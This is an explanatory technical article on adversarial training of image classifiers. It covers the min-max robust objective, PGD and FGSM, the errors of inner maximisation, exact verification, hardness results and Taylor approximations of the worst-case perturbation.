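# Approximating the worst-case perturbation in adversarial training: Taylor expansions, inner-maximisation error and the size of the budget

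## The two nested problems in adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do little damage to the model's output. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values x of a picture and return a probability for each of several classes. These probabilities also depend on the classifier's weights θ, a large set of adjustable numbers. A loss function ℓ(θ, x, y) measures how poorly the probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives y. Ordinary training adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average loss over a collection of labelled pictures.

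Ordinary training can produce a classifier that is accurate but very vulnerable to small changes in its input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.2% of the test photographs correctly. They then changed each colour value by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255, choosing the changes to raise the loss, and accuracy fell to 3.5%. When they trained the same architecture on perturbed photographs, its accuracy was 45.8% under this attack and 87.3% on clean photographs. Later models do much better on both measures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks and 93.6% on clean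 photographs.

### The objective and the budget

Given n labelled pictures, adversarial training tries to solve

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

The perturbation δᵢ has one entry for each colour value of picture i, and the perturbation budget ε caps its size. The expression nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to find, with the weights fixed, the perturbation of a single picture that raises the loss most. The maximum loss, as a function of the weights θ, is the robust loss φ(θ). The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the average of φ over the pictures.

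The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker "moves second", as the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains, and can tailor the perturbation to the finished weights. A classifier therefore gets no credit for resisting perturbations computed for an earlier version of it.

The size of δ depends on the norm that measures it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colours each), which most papers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The standard ℓ∞ budget on that scale is 8/255, or about 0.031 per value, which Mądry and colleagues write as ε = 8. RobustBench uses 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on the larger ImageNet pictures. Papers agree less on the ℓ1 budget, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework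 for robustness testing, covers budgets from 1 to 10. The perturbed picture must also remain valid, with every value between 0 and 1.

Budgets in different norms are hard to compare by their numbers. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by half the brightness range, which the ℓ∞ budget does not. Later bounds depend on the diameter D, the largest Euclidean distance between two allowed perturbations. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, D is about 3.48 for the standard ℓ∞ budget and exactly 1 for the ℓ2 budget.

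### Non-convex in the weights, non-concave in the input

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if that line never passes above it. Downhill search on a convex function cannot get trapped in a minimum that is worse than the best one, and the same holds for uphill search and maxima on a concave function. The outer minimisation would therefore be easy if the loss were convex in the weights θ, and the inner maximisation would be easy if the loss were concave in the perturbation δ. Papers often call the whole min-max problem "non-convex", which does not distinguish between these two properties.

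Either property can fail without the other. Take the toy loss 2 + θ⁴ − 2θ² + θδ − δ², with one weight and one input value. It is concave in δ, with its maximum at δ = θ/2 if the budget allows. It is non-convex in θ, and the robust loss has two separate minima. The reverse happens for a linear classifier with logistic loss, which is convex in the weights but also convex, rather than concave, in the input (though in this case a formula gives the inner maximum). Deep networks generally lack both properties. In theory, the inner failure is more serious. When the inner problem is concave, known algorithms find approximate stationary points in a reasonable number of steps, but *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves that without concavity the number can grow exponentially.

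If the outer search gets stuck, the classifier is less robust than it might have been, but one could still in principle compute its worst-case loss, φ(θ). If the inner search gets stuck, the loss it finds is too low, because no perturbation within the budget can have a loss above φ(θ), and the classifier looks more robust than it is. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can fall because the classifier has become more robust or because the inner search has become worse at finding high-loss perturbations.

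One dimension is enough to see how the inner search gets stuck. Suppose that δ is a single number between −1 and 1 and that, at the current weights, the loss is the larger of two parabolas:

ℓ(δ) = max{ 1 − (δ + 0.4)², 2 − 5(δ − 0.8)² }.

It has a peak of height 1 at δ = −0.4 and a peak of height 2 at δ = 0.8, with a valley between them near δ = 0.26. At the clean input, δ = 0, the slope is −0.8, so uphill is to the left. Gradient ascent with steps of 0.1 times the slope shortens the distance to −0.4 by a fifth each time and converges to the lower peak. The slope there is zero, and nearby values give no sign that the maximum is twice as high. Starting to the right of the valley would lead to the higher peak, and a starting point drawn uniformly from the interval falls there about 37% of the time. A few random restarts would solve this problem, but they may not be enough in 3,072 dimensions.

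Real networks have peaks of this kind. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes networks on which local maxima very close to the clean image misdirect the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. In simulations with two-dimensional inputs and two-layer networks, *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) found a regular landscape when the inputs were small. Unless the allowed perturbation was reduced, larger inputs produced many local optima, and ascent needed many steps to escape them.

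### Projected gradient descent

The standard approximate method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss in spite of its name. It uses the input gradient ∇ₓℓ, a list that gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. For an ℓ∞ budget, one training update on one picture looks like this:

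```
δ ← random point with every entry in [−ε, ε]
repeat K times:
    g ← ∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    clip every entry of δ to [−ε, ε], then every entry of x + δ to [0, 1]
θ ← θ − β · ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)
```

The last line is the outer step. It uses the weight gradient ∇θℓ, the corresponding list for the weights, with a learning rate β. In practice, the gradient is averaged over a batch of pictures. Mądry and colleagues took K = 7 steps of α = 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, used PGD-10, which takes ten steps of the same size. Ten steps add up to 20/255, enough to cross the full width of the allowed box (16/255) from any starting point, but seven are not quite enough. PGD-10 also needs ten input gradients for every weight update, and this computation is the main reason to look for faster approximations.

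How close PGD comes to the true maximum has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, although the maxima lay about as far apart as random points in the box. They took the clustering as evidence that gradient methods will rarely find anything much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Some later results are less reassuring. For one network trained at 8/255, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an accuracy of 51.31% under fifty steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a package of several complementary attacks. AutoAttack therefore found a misclassification that PGD had missed on roughly nine test photographs in a hundred. This gap does not translate directly into a shortfall in loss,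 because with ten classes a misclassified picture can have a lower cross-entropy than a correctly classified one, but it does mean that agreement among many PGD runs is weak evidence that they have found the worst case.

### Three ways for a perturbation to be wrong

Because widely separated maxima can have nearly equal losses, "close to the maximum" can mean several things. Let δ̂ be the perturbation found and δ* a true worst-case perturbation. The value gap is η = φ(θ) − ℓ(θ, δ̂), with x and y omitted from the notation. The location error is the distance ‖δ̂ − δ*‖. The gradient error is ‖∇θℓ(θ, δ̂) − ∇θℓ(θ, δ*)‖, which measures how far the gradient used in training is from the gradient at δ*. Convergence proofs often assume that the inner solver achieves a small value gap, as *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) does, but the outer step uses only the gradient.

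One kind of error can be small while another is large. The examples below use one weight and a δ between −1 and 1.

| Loss | θ | δ̂ | δ* | Value gap | Location error | Gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + θδ | 0.01 | −1 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + θ² + δ | any | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 + δ + θ · max(0, 100δ − 99) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |

With the loss 1 + θδ, the perturbation found gives a loss only 0.02 below the maximum, but its weight gradient is −1 where the true one is +1. The outer step therefore increases θ, which raises the robust loss, 1 + |θ|. Making θ smaller shrinks the value gap towards zero but leaves the gradient error at 2. With 1 + θ² + δ, the perturbation found is the poorest possible solution to the inner problem, but the weight gradient is 2θ for every δ, so training proceeds correctly and only the reported loss is wrong. In the last example,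 δ̂ is close to the true maximiser and gives almost the same loss, but its weight gradient is 0, so the outer step leaves the weights unchanged. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a substantially suboptimal inner solution can mislead the weight update, and note that practitioners usually stop the inner search early.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result on functions defined by a maximum, justifies using the weight gradient at δ*. Under the theorem, the gradient of φ equals ∇θℓ(θ, δ*) if the worst-case perturbation is unique and the loss is smooth enough. Without uniqueness, a step against this gradient can increase the robust loss. For example, the loss θ₂ + 2θ₁δ with |δ| ≤ 1 has robust loss θ₂ + 2|θ₁|. When θ₁ = 0, every allowed δ is a maximiser, and δ = 1 gives the weight gradient (2, 1). A step of size β against it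 lowers θ₂ by β but moves θ₁ to −2β, so the robust loss rises by 3β however small β is. Lowering θ₂ alone would have reduced the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that a nonzero gradient at any inner maximiser gives a descent direction, and *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* refutes that corollary with a counterexample.

### Smoothness constants and curvature

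Bounds that connect the three errors need some limit on how fast gradients change. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, set out the constants that much later work uses. In the Euclidean norm they are the smallest numbers for which the following inequalities hold for all weights θ, θ′ and inputs x, x′:

- ‖∇θℓ(θ, x) − ∇θℓ(θ′, x)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ − θ′‖
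- ‖∇θℓ(θ, x) − ∇θℓ(θ, x′)‖ ≤ L_θx ‖x − x′‖
- ‖∇ₓℓ(θ, x) − ∇ₓℓ(θ, x′)‖ ≤ L_xx ‖x − x′‖

Sinha and colleagues also list a constant for how fast the input gradient changes with the weights, which equals L_θx when the loss has continuous second derivatives. L_θx links the errors most directly, since the gradient error is at most L_θx times the location error. In the last row of the table, L_θx is 100, and a location error of 0.01 produces a gradient error of exactly 1.

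The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, carries the same information locally. For a CIFAR-10 photograph the Hessian in the input has 3,072 rows and columns, about 9.4 million entries. Multiplied by a small displacement, it gives the approximate change in the input gradient. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the loss bends upward and negative where it bends downward. L_xx caps their absolute size. The loss is concave over the budget exactly when no eigenvalue is positive anywhere inside, and strongly concave with constant m > 0 when every eigenvalue is at most −m. An equivalent condition, which Wang and colleagues assume (with the symbol μ for m), is

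ℓ(δ₁) ≤ ℓ(δ₂) + ⟨∇ℓ(δ₂), δ₁ − δ₂⟩ − (m/2)‖δ₁ − δ₂‖² for all allowed δ₁ and δ₂.

Under strong concavity, there is only one maximiser, and any perturbation with a small value gap lies near it. The two-peaked loss is strongly concave with m = 2 around its lower peak and m = 10 around its higher one, but no positive m works for the whole interval. If the budget shrinks from 1 to 0.26, only the left parabola remains within reach, so the inner problem becomes strongly concave and ascent from δ = 0 finds the true maximum at the edge. Wang and colleagues give the same reason for the smaller benefit of their training method at 2/255, writing that a smaller budget makes the inner problem "more concave and easier to solve". Shrinking the budget does not always make the problem concave, because a loss that bends upward at the clean input is non-concave within every budget, however small.

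Some of these constants do not exist for many real networks. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, creates kinks in the loss where the input gradient jumps, so no finite L_xx holds. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth substitutes such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). Wang and colleagues keep ReLU and rely on results that very wide networks are nearly smooth. Even where finite constants exist, one that holds for all weights may be a poor description of the region that training visits. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) estimates a local constant from the largest eigenvalues of the robust loss's Hessian in the weights. The paper's bound on how abruptly the weight gradient of the robust loss can change grows with ε, which suggests that a larger budget also makes the outer problem harder.

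## When the worst-case perturbation can be computed exactly

PGD finds a perturbation but gives no proof that it is the worst one. For some models, one can solve the inner problem exactly, which takes anywhere from evaluating a single formula to many hours of computation.

### Linear models

Take a linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which predicts the sign of the score w·x + b. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is

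ℓ = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

The loss falls as the margin y(w·x + b) rises, so the worst-case perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. A perturbation δ changes the margin by the sum of the terms y wⱼ δⱼ. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can choose each δⱼ separately, and the term is lowest, at −ε|wⱼ|, when δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ). Adding up the terms gives the robust loss:

φ = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

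The limits on pixel values narrow the interval for each δⱼ, but the worst-case value is still one of its two ends. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst-case perturbation is −ε y w/‖w‖₂, and ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁ in the formula.

The formula also shows how much more the worst-case perturbation affects the margin than random noise does. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs has 3,072 weights, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. At the standard budget of 8/255, the worst-case perturbation lowers the margin by 0.96. A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically changes the margin by about 0.017.

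With ten classes, the lead of a wrong class j over the correct class is also linear in the input. Its maximum is the lead on the clean picture plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. Computing this maximum for each of the nine wrong classes is enough to determine whether any allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. It doesn't give the exact maximum cross-entropy, φ, because different perturbations maximise the leads of different wrong classes. But if M is the largest of the nine maxima, φ lies between log(1 + eᴹ) and log(1 + 9eᴹ), which are less than 2.2 apart. Sinha and colleagues describe exact robust optimisation as intractable unless the loss has special structure, and their example of such structure is a simple convex function of a linear function.

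### Exact search in small ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero, and for any fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs the whole network is a linear function. An exact method could therefore use linear programming to find the largest lead within each pattern, then keep the largest overall. If the perturbation can switch k of the ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns, or about a trillion for k = 40. Practical solvers try to rule out most of these patterns without checking each one.

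Mixed-integer programming gives every undecided ReLU an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver then maximises a wrong class's lead over the correct class, subject to all the constraints.

Branch-and-bound methods begin with a conservative approximation, replacing each undecided ReLU with the region between two straight lines (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026). The upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower one passes through the origin with an adjustable slope between 0 and 1. Passing these lines through the network yields a bound on the score. If the bound is too loose to be conclusive, the solver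 picks a ReLU and treats its active and inactive cases separately. Repeated splits produce a search tree, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes as common to most modern verifiers.

A network with one input shows how splitting on a ReLU can tighten a bound. Suppose δ lies between −1 and 1, the score is ReLU(δ) − 2·ReLU(δ − 0.5), and we want to know whether the score can exceed 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at δ = 0.5. Replacing the first ReLU with its upper line, (δ + 1)/2, and the second with a lower line of slope 1/4 gives an upper bound of 0.75, which is too loose to rule out a score above 0.6. Splitting on the first ReLU gives two cases. For δ ≤ 0, both ReLUs are inactive and the score is 0. For δ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals δ exactly, the input of the second lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a lower line of slope 1/2 gives an upper bound of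 0.5. Together, the two cases prove that the score cannot exceed 0.6.

The benchmarks in the yearly competition VNN-COMP indicate the problem sizes that such solvers attempt. Those listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) include the following.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Questions | Time allowed per question |
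|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s on average |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 30 s on average |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 min on average |

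Researchers, many of them from the competing teams, proposed these benchmarks and chose the time limits. A tool that runs out of time scores nothing, so appearing in the table does not mean that any solver answered all the questions. The parameter counts can also be misleading, because some large networks come with easier questions. Some of the VGG16 questions allow changes to only a single pixel. The CIFAR-100 networks are easier to verify partly because they were trained with one of the bounding methods that verifiers use. The transformers are tested with a budget of only 1/255, an eighth of the standard one, and classify about 60% of clean photographs correctly. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bounding on a graphics processor with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming only for the smaller networks. It also won the year before. *The 6th International Verification of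 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new pruning step had cut the tool's running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

Such speeds suit evaluating a few hundred test images better than training. If each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images took the full 100 seconds, one pass through them would occupy a machine for 58 days, and training makes many passes. Moreover, each run of these tools gives only a yes-or-no result, such as whether any wrong class can overtake the correct one. Finding the largest lead a wrong class can gain over the correct one, to within a thousandth of the initial range, would take about ten runs per image if each run halved the range.

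"Exact" also needs qualifying, because most verifiers analyse networks as if they computed with real numbers, but networks run in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules for this reason. A tool that finds a misclassification that holds only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still gets full points, but the misclassification no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof of robustness.

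### Why no fast method works for every ReLU network

The exponential number of patterns does not prove that the problem is hard, since a better method might not need to search them all. The evidence that no efficient method exists comes from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies all m clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that one can check a proposed solution quickly, but an efficient method for finding solutions would also give an efficient method for every other problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

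*Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) translated 3-SAT into a question about ReLU networks. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) restates the result that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a network maps some input in a given box to an output in another given box. Sinha and colleagues turn this into a statement about the inner problem. A compact version of the reduction has four steps.

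1. Give the network one input per variable, with clean value 1/2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/2. Every input can then range from 0 (false) to 1 (true).
2. Turn each clause into a score. For "a or not b or c" the score is 1 − ReLU(b − a − c), which is 0 if the values violate the clause (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 1 for the other combinations of zeros and ones.
3. Rule out fractions, since setting every input to 1/2 would also give each clause a score of 1. For each input x, add the term ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x). It equals |2x − 1| and reaches 1 only at x = 0 and x = 1.
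4. Add everything up. No term exceeds 1, so the total reaches m + n exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses.

Anyone who could compute the maximum efficiently could compare it with m + n and so solve 3-SAT. The network needs only m + 2n ReLUs, and rescaling its weights gives the same result for a budget of any size. Gradient ascent also fails on this network, because all clause scores are constant close to the clean input, so the gradient pushes each input towards 0 or 1 without any information about the formula.

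Maximising some quadratic and cubic polynomials is hard in the same way, so this kind of hardness does not require ReLU kinks. For smooth losses, Sinha and colleagues make the inner problem easy only by replacing the fixed budget with a sufficiently large penalty on the perturbation.

### Training is harder still

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compare the difficulty of attacking a classifier with that of training a robust one. For inputs stored with finite precision, they prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within the budget is NP-complete, for ℓ∞ and the other ℓp norms. Finding weights that make the classifier robust is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if it has to be robust on only one input.

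Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that one could solve in NP if a helper answered any NP question instantly. An attacker asks whether there *exists* a perturbation that changes the prediction, whereas a trainer asks whether there *exist* weights such that *all* perturbations leave it unchanged. The proof uses logical formulas with the same "exists, for all" structure as the trainer's question, and turns some of their variables into the network's weights and the rest into its inputs. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP. If so, even a perfect and instantaneous solver for the inner problem would not make robust training efficient in every case.

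This theorem has less bearing on ordinary networks than its wording suggests. Setting the last layer's weights to zero in an ordinary network makes the output constant and therefore robust. The hard cases must restrict the weights to exclude such solutions. In practice, the demand for accuracy excludes them, but the theorem makes no assumption about accuracy.

### Local min-max points and the size of the neighbourhood

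Since the global problem is so hard, one might settle for a pair of weights θ and perturbation δ in which neither can be improved by a small change. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) study this weaker goal in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*. For a tolerance a and radius r, the pair (θ, δ) is an approximate local min-max point if no change of θ within distance r lowers the loss by a or more, and no change of δ within distance r raises it by a or more.

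The difficulty depends on r. Let G bound the slope of the loss, and let L bound how fast its gradient changes in θ and δ together.

- For r < a/G, every pair qualifies, because the loss cannot change by a over so short a distance.
- For r < √(2a/L), such points always exist. Finding one is nonetheless PPAD-complete once r is at least √(a/L).
- For r comparable to the whole allowed region, there may be no such point, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard.

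With a = 0.01, G = 1 and L = 10, every pair qualifies when r is below 0.01, finding one becomes hard at about 0.032, and one is guaranteed to exist up to about 0.045. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no efficient search is known. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A solution can fail to exist when the neighbourhood is large. For example, if the loss is (θ − δ)² and both variables lie between 0 and 1, the minimiser can always lower the loss by moving θ towards δ, unless they are already equal, and the maximiser can always raise it by moving δ away from θ.

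Ordinary minimisation is much easier than finding a min-max point. Projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to L/a. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding a min-max point using only the loss and its gradient takes a number of evaluations exponential in at least one of 1/a, L, G and the dimension.

Their hardness proof didn't cover adversarial training, because it needed coupled constraints, which make the allowed perturbations depend on the weights. In adversarial training the budget is the same for all weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) gave a simpler and stronger proof but still needed coupling. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) removed this requirement in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They proved PPAD-hardness when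 each player moves freely in its own box, for the closely related task of finding a point at which simultaneous gradient descent and ascent barely moves.

Local min-max points may be the wrong goal for training. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) gives the example θδ − δ³/3, with δ between −2 and 2. Its only equilibrium, meaning a point where both gradients vanish or push against a boundary, is (0, 0). The robust loss there is 8/3, whereas its minimum is 2/3, at θ = 1. An algorithm that found the equilibrium would therefore end with four times the lowest achievable robust loss.

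The attacker's budget ε is connected to the radius r in the solution concept through the diameter D of the set of allowed perturbations. If D is below a/G, every allowed perturbation comes within a of the maximum. If D is at most r, a local maximum in the sense above is also a global maximum to within a. Ostrovskii and colleagues see the neighbourhood's role as a hint that a small enough budget might make the whole problem tractable.

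### An exact method for problems that are convex in the weights

Structure in the outer problem can help too. The EXOTIC algorithm (Maheshwari, Pimpalkhare and Chatterjee, 2025) converges to the global min-max value even when the loss is not concave in the perturbation. The loss must be continuous, be convex in the weights for every perturbation, and grow without limit as the weights do. The set of allowed weights must be closed and convex, and the set of allowed perturbations must be closed and bounded.

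The key step replaces the infinitely many perturbations with a finite list. If there are p weights, the min-max value equals

max over δ₁, …, δₚ₊₁ of [ min over θ of max over i of ℓ(θ, δᵢ) ].

For a fixed list, the problem in brackets is convex, so a standard solver can solve it. EXOTIC searches over the lists by dividing their space into a tree of ever smaller cells and spending most of its computation on the promising ones. If the convex solver converges exponentially fast, the error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/q) for a computing budget of N, where q measures how widely the near-optimal lists spread. The method also covers the reverse case, a loss that is non-convex in the weights and concave in the perturbation.

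Minimising the loss on a list of perturbations that attains the correct value can still give the wrong weights. For the loss θδ, with both variables between 0 and 1, the list (0, 0) attains the correct value of 0. Every θ minimises the loss on that list, but only θ = 0 minimises the robust loss. Maheshwari and colleagues give conditions that rule this out, such as strict convexity of both objectives.

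Deep networks are not convex in their weights, but training only the last layer, with the other layers frozen and a penalty on large weights, would meet the requirements. With 512 features and ten classes, that layer has 5,120 weights. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the list would then contain 5,121 perturbations of 3,072 values each, or almost 16 million numbers. The search is feasible only if q is far smaller than 5,120.

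### Hard networks and trained networks

The hardness theorems show only that difficult networks exist. The reduction from 3-SAT uses a hand-built network, and nothing in it implies that training produces similar ones. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, but they still expect the gap between attack and defence to matter in practice, because two-layered logical formulas are much harder for real solvers than ordinary ones. The same analogy could also suggest that attacks are often easier in practice than in the worst case, since modern solvers handle many large formulas from industry even though 3-SAT is NP-complete.

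Their paper also tests this directly, using about 2,300 test pictures from each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each dataset, they trained three architectures in three ways (ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and a variant of adversarial training that makes the exact problem easier to solve). For every picture and network, they used the mixed-integer solver MIPVerify to compute the exact decision-boundary distance, which is the smallest ℓ∞ change that alters the prediction. For comparison, they ran six standard attacks, including PGD and FGSM, along with plain random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example found by any of the seven.

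| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the distance | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Pictures with an error below 1/255 | 79.81% | 98.40% |
| R² of a straight-line fit to the exact distance | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Pictures left out because MIPVerify had not reached the optimum | 11.95% | 16.30% |

An R² of 1 would mean that a linear correction recovers the exact distance every time. A faster setting of the same attacks did about equally well, with average overestimates of 4.65% and 2.04%. This setting took about eight hours on a desktop computer, while the main experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, roughly one core-hour for each pair of picture and network.

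Errors of this size rarely matter for a fixed budget. If every distance came out 2.21% too high, an attack at 8/255 would miss adversarial examples only for pictures whose true distance is between about 7.83/255 and 8/255. Good perturbations are therefore easy to find on these networks, and the exact solver spends most of its time proving that no better one exists. This is compatible with NP-hardness, because a search can find the best perturbation long before anyone can prove it is the best.

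The result may not hold for adversarial training in general. The averages omit the pictures that MIPVerify could not finish, and the attacks may well do worst on those. The comparison also uses the best result from seven attack methods, while training normally relies on one, and it measures distance to the boundary rather than the value gap or the gradient error. The networks are also very small, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and even with ordinary training they classify only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The larger of the competition's CIFAR-100 networks has nearly fifty times as many parameters as the largest of these.

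## Computing a perturbation from a linear or quadratic approximation

Exact solvers are far too slow for training, so most methods replace the loss with a simpler function and maximise that instead. The usual replacement is a Taylor approximation, which matches the loss and its first few derivatives at a chosen centre. With the clean input x as the centre and the weights fixed,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …,

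where g is the input gradient at x and H is the Hessian in the input. The order-zero approximation keeps only ℓ(x). It makes all perturbations look equally harmful, so training with it amounts to ordinary training. Order one adds g·δ, and a formula gives the maximum. Order two adds the curvature term, which an algorithm can maximise if the budget is in the ℓ2 norm. The error of each approximation depends on the size of the budget.

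### Order one: the dual norm

The first-order problem is to maximise g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The maximum is ε‖g‖\*, where the dual norm ‖g‖\* is the largest value of g·δ when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. For each norm, one can find the dual norm by bounding g·δ from above and finding a perturbation that reaches the bound.

- For an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points in the direction of g.
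- For an ℓ∞ budget, each entry can be chosen separately, as for linear classifiers. The best choice is δⱼ = ε sign(gⱼ), which gives ε‖g‖₁.
- For an ℓ1 budget, g·δ is at most the largest |gⱼ| times the sum of the |δⱼ|. Spending the whole budget on the entry with the largest |gⱼ| gives equality.

As an example, take two input values, the gradient g = (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1.

| Budget | Maximiser | Predicted increase | In the example |
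|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ε g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.06, −0.08), increase 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | ε sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, −0.1), increase 0.7 |
| ℓ1 | ±ε on the entry with the steepest slope | ε‖g‖∞ | (0, −0.1), increase 0.4 |

The ℓ∞ increase is the largest because, for the same ε, the ℓ∞ box contains the ℓ2 disc, which contains the ℓ1 diamond.

The ℓ∞ formula is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived it by linearising the loss in this way. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same linear problem for a general norm and obtains both FGSM and its ℓ2 counterpart, the fast gradient method. Each method needs only one input gradient.

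Pixel values must also stay within [0, 1]. With an ℓ∞ budget, clipping x + δ to this range still gives the exact maximiser of the linear function, but clipping an ℓ2 step can leave part of the budget unused. With an ℓ1 budget of 10, the whole budget can't be used on a single value, since each value can change by at most 1. The exact solution is then to change the value with the steepest slope as far as the limits allow, then the next steepest, and so on until the budget runs out.

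Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM because they thought neural networks behave almost linearly over small distances, and they took the success of such a crude attack as evidence for this. On MNIST digits with a budget of 0.25, FGSM caused an error rate of 89.4% in a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Training the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and FGSM-perturbed digits reduced this rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% when every pixel changed by exactly ±0.25 and 90.4% when the changes were uniformly random. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters much more than its size. But 17.9% is the error rate under the one-step attack used in training, so it is weak evidence about the true worst case.

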